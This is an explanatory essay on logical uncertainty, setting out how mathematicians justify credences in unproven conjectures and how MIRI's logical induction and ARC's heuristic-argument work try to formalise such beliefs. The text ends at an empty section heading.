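# Mathematicians' beliefs about unproven conjectures as a model for logical uncertainty in AI

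## Why is it hard to put a probability on an unproven conjecture?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, the kind that more thinking alone could remove. Mathematicians, for example, regard some conjectures (precise statements proposed as true but neither proved nor refuted) as nearly certain and others as doubtful. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Probability theory is the usual tool for handling credences, but it fails when the statement is mathematical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, took up the problem in the 2010s. An AI system with limited time to reason will, like a mathematician, face questions that it cannot settle before it has to act.

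### Facts about the world and facts about programs

Someone who doesn't know how a hidden coin landed is missing a fact about the outside world, and has to look to find out. But people can also be uncertain when no such fact is missing. Imagine a program that checks every text shorter than a googol symbols (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) for a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then prints either "proof found" or "no proof found". In 2015 a programmer could have understood every line of this program without knowing what it would print, and no computer could have finished running it.

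Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used the example of a box to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which set out MIRI's research agenda. A ball goes in at the top of the box, runs through a complicated machine and drops out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about which machine is inside. But a person who knows exactly how the machine is built may still be unable to work out where the ball will go, and standard probability theory does not cover this case because it assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

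Four mathematical statements recur in discussions of the problem:

- The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers thin out. In one equivalent form, the count of primes up to a number x never strays from a standard smooth estimate by more than a fixed multiple of √x · log x.
- The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do.
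- Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 16 is the sum of 13 and 3. Leonhard Euler gave it this form in 1742 in answer to a letter from Christian Goldbach, according to The Irish Times' *Goldbach’s conjecture*.
- P≠NP is the claim that, for some problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but cannot find one quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

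All four conjectures were open when the researchers discussed below wrote about them. The Riemann hypothesis has been a theorem since November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified a proof of it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Mathematicians were not equally confident of all four. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) described the profession as extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and quietly confident, a little short of certain, of the Riemann hypothesis. Few mathematicians attach numbers to such judgments, though. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) suggests this may be because people are hazy about what a "60% chance" would mean here, since whether a proof exists is not random.

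### The argument from a digit of π

The haziness has a precise source. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, MIRI's main paper on the subject, located it with a single digit. Let φ stand for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then the statement 1+1=2 implies φ, because φ follows from arithmetic anyway and needs no help from the premise. Now take a basic law of probability: if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B holds in every situation in which A holds. Putting the two together gives

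Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ).

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and logic, which require logically equivalent statements to have the same probability. Suppose φ says that a particular decimal digit of π is 7. If φ is true, computing the digit proves it, so φ is logically equivalent to 1+1=2 and a coherent reasoner must be certain of it. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the reasoner must give φ a probability of 0. Coherence therefore rules out "about one in ten", the natural answer for someone who has never computed the digit.

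The law about Pr(A) and Pr(B) concerns implications that hold in every consistent description of the world. A calculation from the definition of π settles the digit, so no consistent description gives it a different value. The coin, however, lands tails in some consistent descriptions. If it in fact landed heads, "If 1+1=2, then the coin landed heads" is true, because elementary logic counts a conditional as true whenever its second half is true, but this doesn't mean that one had to be certain of heads beforehand.

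*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, states the conclusion more carefully than the original did. It says that probabilistic reasoners cannot be uncertain about logical facts "so long as their beliefs respect basic logical constraints". The arithmetic of probability allows anyone to assign 0.1 to φ, but the difficulty comes from requiring credences to respect every logical relation, including those that nobody has discovered yet.

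As with the digit, a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms is already certain about any conjecture that has a proof or a refutation, however long. If a proof of the twin prime conjecture exists, for example, the reasoner is already certain that the conjecture is true. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, if a computer could list them, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Coherence permits credences between 0 and 1 for those statements, but this exception does not help mathematicians much, because they do not know in advance which conjectures it covers.

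The cost becomes plain when new evidence comes in. In work published in 2014 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. That is a long way from a distance of 2, but it is a step in the same direction, and Garrabrant and colleagues recalled being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture. They asked by how much one should. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence T in the light of evidence Z, is

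Pr(T given Z) = Pr(Z given T) × Pr(T) / Pr(Z).

Let T be the twin prime conjecture and Z Zhang's theorem. T implies Z, so Pr(Z | T) is 1, and by Bayes' theorem the new credence in T is the old one divided by Pr(Z). A mathematician who had given T a credence of 0.85 and Z a credence of 0.90 would raise the credence in T to about 0.94 after learning of Zhang's proof. But a coherent reasoner gives every theorem a credence of 1, so it would have been certain of Z before Zhang proved it, and the proof would not change its credence in T. The mathematician's credence in T rises only because the 0.90 was incoherent, and probability theory gives no way to judge whether 0.90 was the right place to start.

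### Dutch books

The classic argument against simply accepting incoherent credences comes from betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. That person considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns one dollar. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this type in the 1930s to support the laws of probability.

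By the same test, anyone who knows a theorem that you don't know can run a Dutch book against you. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and a bookmaker has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookmaker gives the person 10 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the digit is a 7, and collects the dollar. If it is anything else, the bookmaker sells the person the same ticket for 10 cents, and the ticket is worthless. A bookmaker who had peeked at a hidden coin could also take someone's money, but that would just be inside information, because the coin could have landed the other way and the bet could have paid. With the digit, there is no consistent state of affairs in which the person comes out ahead, so the bet meets de Finetti's definition of a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990) with the observation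 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the victim doesn't know.

The Dutch book argument seems to prove too much. MIRI's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents it along with a reply, that human mathematicians do not seem to find uncertainty about mathematics any harder to handle than uncertainty about the weather. If they reason well while remaining open to Dutch books, then good reasoning does not require immunity to all Dutch books. The survey suggests counting only the bets that a bookmaker could work out quickly, an idea that MIRI's theory of logical induction had already turned into a definition in 2016.

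### Earlier work on limited reasoners

Statisticians and philosophers recognised this difficulty long before anyone connected it with AI safety. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who saw in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for reasoners who lack it. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, gave the example in 1967 of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with probability theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted to extend the theory to take this cost into account.

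Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, proposed in the same year to loosen the rules of probability. Under this kind of proposal, a reasoner need not respect the law Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody has shown that A implies B. The digit of π then causes no contradiction, because nobody has calculated it yet. Gaifman's *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004) combines a philosophical account of limited deductive ability with a rigorous way of assigning probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic. On that account, two logically equivalent statements may have different probabilities, and a person's subjective probabilities change with the context.

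Loosening the rules allows an answer of "one in ten" about the digit, but doesn't make it a better answer than "nine in ten". Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to the whole family of proposals, saying that they leave open what credence to assign before a proof is found, which is the only time a mathematician needs a credence.

### Why MIRI wanted a theory

Soares and Fallenstein argued that an AI system would spend nearly all of its time uncertain about some of what follows from what it knows. It has to draw conclusions to predict the consequences of a plan, predict the effect of running a piece of software or interpret an observation, and it will not have time to draw them all. They wanted to be able to trust such conclusions in systems more capable than people. Extensive testing plus a feeling that the system would keep working did not satisfy them, since a capable system might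 behave quite differently outside the test. They asked for an account of what it means for logically uncertain reasoning to be reliable.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their example of theory guiding practice. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No machine can do that, but the description gave engineers an ideal to approximate. One favourable case does not show that theory has to come first, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields application preceded theory. They claim only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes could be fatal. In comments published in 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, a MIRI researcher said that practical AI systems would almost certainly not run on formal logic, but defended logic as a setting in which to study reasoning under heavy deductive limits.

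The agenda divides the problem in two. One question is which possibilities the reasoner should consider. A person who wonders about the program that searches for a proof can imagine it printing either "proof found" or "no proof found", yet one of these outcomes is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call such outcomes impossible possibilities. The standard treatment, which goes back to work by Gaifman in 1964, spreads probability over the consistent ways of assigning "true" or "false" to every sentence of a formal language. No limited reasoner can tell which assignments are consistent, so Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it could keep any assignment that looks consistent so far and discard it once a contradiction turns up.

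The other question is what prior to use, meaning how much probability each assignment should get before the reasoner has proved anything. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive prior in 2013, but in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer program can even approximate it. Updating a computable prior on each new theorem does not work either, as *Embedded Agency* explains. By Gödel's theorem, no computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich theory such as arithmetic, so a computable prior contains no fully correct hypothesis. New theorems keep ruling out the most probable hypotheses, and the reasoner's credences swing back and forth without settling on reasonable values.

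In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote a separate report on these problems, *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*. According to its abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report*, most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and no satisfactory theory of it exists yet.

### What MIRI asks of mathematicians

That abstract doesn't mention mathematicians, and the agenda's section on logical uncertainty names no conjecture, using the contraption in the box as its running example. But in *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues begin with the uncertainty that every student of mathematics has felt about conjectures with "quite a bit of evidence", and they name the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture. They also use Goldbach's conjecture as an example of the sentences to which their reasoner assigns probabilities. *Plausibility and probability in deductive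 reasoning* uses both Goldbach's conjecture and P≠NP as examples.

In these opening pages, the example of mathematicians shows only that people have credences about mathematics and revise them in response to evidence. In the list of seventeen features that Garrabrant and colleagues would like a good reasoner to have, mathematicians are also evidence that some of the features are attainable. One feature is self-trust, the expectation that one's future beliefs about a hard problem will be more accurate than one's present beliefs. Gödel and later logicians proved that strong forms of self-trust are impossible inside a formal proof system. Human mathematicians nevertheless trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time, so some weaker form must be available. Another feature is the ability to reason from a false premise. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. But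 a mathematician who is asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false is likely to give a specific answer, that there would be elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) that lack a property called modularity.

None of these texts requires an AI system to share mathematicians' actual credences, such as those of number theorists about twin primes. The central requirement in *Logical Induction* is that a reasoner cannot be exploited through bets. Garrabrant and colleagues do write that extreme confidence in an unproven proposition would be worrying in a reasoner, while Gowers reports such confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. The conflict is mostly one of wording, because they go on to rule out a credence stuck at exactly 0 or 1, which still allows a credence of 0.999.

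*Embedded Agency* comes closest to using mathematical practice as a standard. One of its objections to fixing a prior and updating on proofs is that this method does not seem to capture "mathematical intuition and heuristic conjecture very well". This objection matters only if mathematicians' intuitions about unproven statements are worth capturing.

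## Why do mathematicians believe conjectures they cannot prove?

George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician, thought that intuitions about unproven statements follow describable patterns. He set out several in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), drawing partly on his own research. For example, a conjecture becomes much more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true after looking very improbable in itself. The conjecture gains only a little credibility if the confirmed consequence already looked probable.

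Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains both patterns with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that a conjecture A implies a statement B, and that somebody finds B to be true. Either A is true, in which case B had to be true as well, or A is false and B just happens to hold. The first possibility has probability Pr(A), and the second has probability Pr(B given not-A) × Pr(not-A). The new credence in A is the first possibility's share of the total:

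Pr(A given B) = Pr(A) / (Pr(A) + Pr(B given not-A) × Pr(not-A)).

A mathematician who knows that A implies B might start with a credence of 0.5 in A. If B had only a 5% chance of being true with A false, confirming B raises that credence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 0.95. If B had a 90% chance of being true with A false, the credence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53.

Gowers calls this reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because it seldom involves actual numbers. How strongly a statement B supports a conjecture A depends largely on Pr(B given not-A), which people with different knowledge will judge differently. Let A be Goldbach's conjecture and B the statement that 10,000,000 is a sum of two primes. A beginner who thinks large primes are rare might find B impressive. A number theorist learns almost nothing from B, because there are so many primes below 10,000,000 that two of them almost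 certainly add up to it, even if Goldbach's conjecture fails for some other number.

### Predicting the number of twin primes

Number theorists use a random model of the primes to judge what would happen anyway. They assume that primes behave like randomly chosen numbers of the right density, apart from known divisibility patterns. The prime number theorem of 1896 gives this density as about one prime in every log n numbers near a large number n, where log is the natural logarithm.

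The model can predict how many pairs of twin primes lie below 100 million. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(log n)². Adding this up over all n gives about 333,500 pairs. But the two numbers are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which means that both avoid the factor 2 half of the time instead of a quarter of the time, and the estimate doubles. The factor 3 works the other way. Two independent numbers both avoid it with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, while n and n + 2 both avoid it only one time in three, so the estimate shrinks by a factor of 3/4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the combined factor to about 1.3203. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the resulting formula in 1923:

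number of pairs below x ≈ 1.3203 × ∫₂ˣ dt/(log t)².

For x = 100 million, the formula gives 440,368 pairs. The actual number, counted by computer, is 440,312, so the prediction is off by about one part in 8,000.

A list of twin primes, however long, is weak evidence for the conjecture on its own, because the pairs could still run out. The numerical agreement is much stronger evidence, because a formula derived from randomness would be unlikely to come so close if the primes were not random in the relevant way. Since the integral grows without limit, the model predicts infinitely many pairs.

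Gowers argues that the model can support the twin prime conjecture even though it more or less implies the conjecture and so can't be more probable than the conjecture. Tests can raise the credence in the model, and the credence in the conjecture then has to rise with it. The model is also much easier to test than the conjecture, because it makes numerical predictions about many different questions. Gowers reports that it passes these tests, with one or two exceptions that number theorists understand well.

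### Do checked cases count?

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that such checks do not raise mathematicians' confidence much, and should not. Almost all numbers lie beyond any limit computers can reach, so the checked ones are "minuscule" and may not be typical.

In a notorious example from number theory, the number of primes below x is smaller than the standard smooth estimate for every x that can be checked directly. Many believed this was true for all x, but Littlewood proved that it is not, as Franklin (2020) recounts in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*. Corfield (2001) writes in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* that a reversal probably occurs near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

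Counting cases does even worse in a simple mathematical model. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession covers draws from a bag of white and black balls in unknown proportions. After m white balls and no black ones, the probability that the next n are all white is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Corfield notes that if checking a conjecture were like drawing from the bag, no number of successes could raise the credence above zero for a universal statement (a claim that every whole number has some checkable property). Any positive credence has to come from background knowledge.

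Gowers's reply to Baker draws on such knowledge. Baker's objection matters only if there is some reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative. For Goldbach's conjecture, tables show that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes rises steadily on average, as Baker had also pointed out. So if small numbers are unusual, it is because they are the most likely to be counterexamples.

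Gowers adds that the counts match the random model's predictions almost exactly. For example, the model predicts that multiples of 3 have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p cannot be a multiple of 3, so it is more likely to be prime. For the conjecture to fail at some enormous n, n − p would have to be non-prime for every prime p below n, even though smaller numbers show no sign of such a pattern.

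This does not fully answer Baker's worry, since every numerical test of the random model also stops at a finite limit. But theory also supports the model. For example, mathematicians have proved that every odd number from 9 onwards is a sum of three odd primes.

### The case for the Riemann hypothesis before its proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges, and extends to every complex number s except 1. The function has zeros at the negative even integers. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, so they lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

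J. P. Gram had found 15 zeros on the line by 1903. According to Franklin, the tally was 1,041 in the mid-1930s, 1.5 billion in 1986 and 10 trillion in 2004. Andrew Odlyzko, a leading expert on these computations, also checked 175 million consecutive zeros much further out, around the 10²⁰th, and found no exception there either. This was a more stringent test because there were reasons to expect counterexamples near unusually high peaks of the function, which are rare.

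Many experts put more weight on other evidence. In 1940 André Weil proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for a family of zeta functions that come from curves over finite number systems, and in the 1970s mathematicians proved his conjectures about a wider class. Corfield quotes a number theorist who called this analogy "certainly the best reason" to believe the hypothesis, though Franklin reports that some experts doubted how close it was. The zeros also appeared to be spaced like the eigenvalues of large random matrices (characteristic numbers of square arrays with random entries). This resemblance led to precise predictions that nobody would otherwise have guessed, and computations agreed with them, which is another example of Pólya's first pattern.

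There was also a theorem that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line. This is stronger evidence for the claim about all of them than it sounds. Gowers explains that one would expect the zeros of such a natural function either to all lie on the line or to scatter around it, and that it would be strange if most but not all of them lay on it.

Odlyzko nevertheless remained agnostic. He warned that the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the region around the 10²⁰th zero does not show what happens much higher up. In terms of the formula, he was saying that the computations might well have looked the same if the hypothesis were false. The proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 has ruled out the large counterexample he thought possible, but his point about how little the computed zeros could establish was good.

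### Thousands of chances to fail

P≠NP makes no numerical predictions of this kind. In a passage that Gowers quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the strongest evidence for it is the record of research on algorithms. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, so a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists have found fast methods for thousands of other problems. If any problem had turned out to belong to both groups, P would equal NP, so the hypothesis has had thousands of chances to fail.

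In some of these near misses, the known fast methods stop exactly where the NP-complete problems begin. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. A fast method can satisfy about 7/8 of the conditions, and Johan Håstad proved that satisfying any larger fixed fraction is NP-complete.

However, these chances to fail are not independent. If P equals NP through an algorithm too intricate for anyone to have found, the two lists would look just as they do now. Researchers do sometimes find surprising algorithms. In 2017 László Babai published a far faster method than anyone expected for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Gowers therefore considers P≠NP almost certain, but slightly less so than Goldbach's conjecture.

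### What is a probability of a fixed truth?

Mathematicians can use Bayes' theorem to revise credences, but it does not explain what a credence in a mathematical statement means. Gowers approaches this question through a number he defined as 1,000,000 plus the number formed by the 201st to 205th digits of 2¹²⁰⁰. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before doing the calculation he gave his number a 7% chance of being prime. The digits are 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime.

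The number was prime all along, but Gowers defends the 7% by treating his recipe as one of many he could just as well have used, such as starting at the 130th digit or taking digits of √2. About 7% of such recipes yield a prime. The choice of class matters, because the last five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ form an even number that cannot be prime.

Goldbach's conjecture is harder to assign to a class. Gowers proposes that a credence in a conjecture is a credence about whether a certain kind of reason exists. He relies on his "no-coincidence principle", that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, an outrageous coincidence would have to occur among the primes, and something would have to explain it. Such explanations seem to be very rare, and centuries of work on the primes have not produced a hint of one. The probability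 is then a judgment about how often coincidences of that general type have explanations.

Corfield describes a case in which mathematicians acted on such an expectation. John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in a series from the nineteenth-century study of elliptic curves, is one more than 196,883, a number attached to an enormous algebraic structure called the monster group. Colleagues told him he was talking nonsense. But the next coefficient, 21,493,760, is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and both of the large numbers in that sum are also attached to the monster group. A few more sums like this made a connection nearly certain, and Richard Borcherds eventually explained it. Mathematicians were persuaded by far fewer matches than the billions of zeros that had left Odlyzko undecided about the Riemann hypothesis.

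The principle can also mislead. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Someone who had not seen this number before would reasonably have bet heavily against its being so close. Advanced number theory explains why it is, but only someone who knew something special about 163 would have suspected a reason.

### Which statements are natural?

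Gowers made up a conjecture that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. Every computation done on Goldbach's conjecture fits Gowers's version equally well, yet nobody believes his version. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for science with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards, so all the emeralds seen so far are grue as well as green.

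Gowers answers that the made-up conjecture would be false if the primes kept behaving as expected. Its falsehood would require no coincidence, so the no-coincidence principle does not support it. He also suggests that a statement is more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants. The ½ in the Riemann hypothesis is not arbitrary, because the symmetry of a closely related function picks out the line with real part ½.

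The most natural guess also changes as we learn more. Suppose we put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line. With one to five points, the circle is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so the natural guess for six is 32. But a short argument shows that the number of regions cannot grow faster than the fourth power of the number of points, which rules out endless doubling. The simplest remaining formula gives 31, which is correct.

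Gowers admits that he has no definition of a coincidence or a "nice formula" that would withstand every puzzle like Goodman's. He also has no justification for the principle beyond its success so far.

### Is there a correct degree of belief?

In *Logical probability and the strength of mathematical conjectures* (2016), Franklin describes the support that evidence gives a conjecture as "a strictly logical degree of partial implication". On this view, a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree, whatever anyone feels about it, although Franklin doubts that we could usually calculate that degree.

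That a conjecture is already either true or false poses no special difficulty for Franklin, because two statements can stand in several logical relations at once. Before the Greeks developed geometry, people could measure many triangles with equal sides, find that the angles were always equal too, and conclude that the next such triangle would be the same. The later proof did not make their reasoning bad. But Franklin's view is of limited help in an actual dispute. Enrico Bombieri, a number theorist, was much less willing than Odlyzko to accept that the Riemann hypothesis might have a large counterexample. If Franklin is right, at most one of them had judged the evidence correctly, but his theory gives no way to find out which.

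Corfield argues that versions of Bayesianism that demand logical omniscience cannot describe mathematicians. Among the remaining versions, he contrasts Pólya's with that of the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who learned much from Pólya. Jaynes wanted rules by which any two rational agents with the same information would arrive at the same probabilities, and he imagined a robot that followed them. Pólya held that evidence moves everyone's credence in the same direction, but that how far it moves can differ between two equally expert mathematicians. He also said, "I think you can never build a machine that will draw plausible inferences." Corfield thinks that philosophers can make progress with Pólya's looser version.

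### Turning the principle into a program

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, is attempting something close to what Pólya ruled out. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical statement credible without proving it. Such arguments often begin by treating two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. The twin prime calculation first assumed independence, which gave 333,500 pairs, and then corrected for divisibility by 2, 3 and so on.

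They proposed Boolean circuits as a simple setting. These are networks of logic gates that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1, and the task is to estimate how often a random input produces a 1. Suppose the last gate gives a 1 only if two earlier gates both give a 1, and each of those gives a 1 for half of all inputs. The first estimate is one quarter. If someone then shows that the two earlier gates always disagree, the estimate should drop to zero.

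In 2025, Eric Neyman restated Gowers's principle for circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. He used reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The "outrageous coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have roughly one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none would is below 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet for some circuits none do. A circuit that flips every bit is one example, for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

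Neyman's conjecture is that there is a single fast checking program that reads a circuit along with a short piece of advice, and that meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

As with P≠NP, "fast" and "short" mean bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, here the size of the circuit. The advice serves as a heuristic argument, so the program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. If no such errors were allowed, the conjecture would become the claim that NP = coNP, meaning that every problem with short, checkable proofs of "yes" answers also has them for "no" answers. Gowers calls that consequence extraordinary. Neyman suspects that his own conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the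 property by chance.

ARC also needs a substitute for Gowers's notion of naturalness, and Jacob Hilton, its vice president of research, hopes to use the length of a statement's description. About a thousand possibilities take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten will happen, and none of those needs a reason.

The intended application is to neural networks. A trained network performs far better than one with random settings, and by the no-coincidence principle something in its structure should explain why. The explanation need not be understandable to people. ARC wants to use it in calculations, for instance to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith in such explanations and change direction.

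The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025), of predicting a network's behaviour from its internal workings at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieved this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of network, with very wide layers. But these networks were untrained, with random parameters, so they had no learned structure to explain.

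Finding such structure is much harder. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in June 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation in 2026, considers it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that people or programs can find the explanations for neural networks without unreasonable effort. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

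## How does logical induction formalise such beliefs, and what does it leave out?

MIRI's researchers first solved two parts of the problem separately, as *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports. One method learns logical relations, such as when two statements about a program's output can't both be true. The probabilities of those statements should add up to at most 1, even before anyone can run the program. The other method learns frequencies. If about a tenth of the known digits of π are 7s, a digit that nobody has computed should get a 10% chance of being a 7. Neither method helped with the other's task, and the two looked hard to combine. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues derived both abilities, and several more, from a single requirement about betting.

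### A market in mathematical statements

A community of mathematicians might add a few machine-checked proofs to a public database each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a growing list of theorems a deductive process. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner also announces its credences, which serve as prices. A share in Goldbach's conjecture pays $1 if the conjecture is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.98 means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 98 cents.

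The reasoner's opponents are traders, programs that place orders each day based on the history of prices. A trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Some shares will never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute their statements. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the listed theorems, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" to check consistency. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, these holdings are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, even if nobody ever proves either φ or ψ on its own.

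A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This is a much weaker requirement than immunity to every Dutch book. A trader with a built-in theorem that the reasoner hasn't learned yet can still make money, but not an unlimited amount at limited risk.

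### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every deductive process, a computer program can produce such prices. This is difficult because the prices have to take account of the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, it would profit at every possible price. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously as prices change, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

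To price many statements at once, the program relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each statement that the trader would buy and lowering the price of each that it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to an unchanged list that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain over all days to $1.

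The program merges all the traders into one. It adds a new trader each day, caps each trader's losses and gives less weight to later ones. If any single trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, because that single trader's weighted winnings would be unlimited while the others' combined losses would stay bounded. But the program sets prices so that the merged trader gains at most a dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

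### Pricing a distant digit of π

Suppose each day the market prices a new statement of the form "this digit of π is a 7". The digits must be too far out for any trader to compute in time, so Garrabrant and colleagues choose their positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast.

If the price stays at 50 cents, a trader can sell a share each time. It receives 50 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains about 40 cents a share on average. To limit its risk, it waits until the deductive process has settled one digit before it bets on another. Its winnings still grow without limit, which cannot happen with a logical inductor. If the price stayed at 4 cents, a trader could gain about 6 cents a share by buying. The prices of new statements must therefore approach 10 cents, although the price of each one goes to $0 or $1 once its digit is known.

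The argument assumes that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient trader can pick out a group with a different proportion. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. A logical inductor does not need such a proof. If 12% of the digits turned out to be 7s, with no further pattern, the price would approach 12 cents.

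When Gowers gave his number a 7% chance of being prime, the figure depended on which other numbers he compared it with. In logical induction's market, a trader can use any class of statements it can efficiently recognise. If the statements in a class are true more or less often than their prices imply, a trader can profit from the difference until the prices reflect it.

### What else a logical inductor learns

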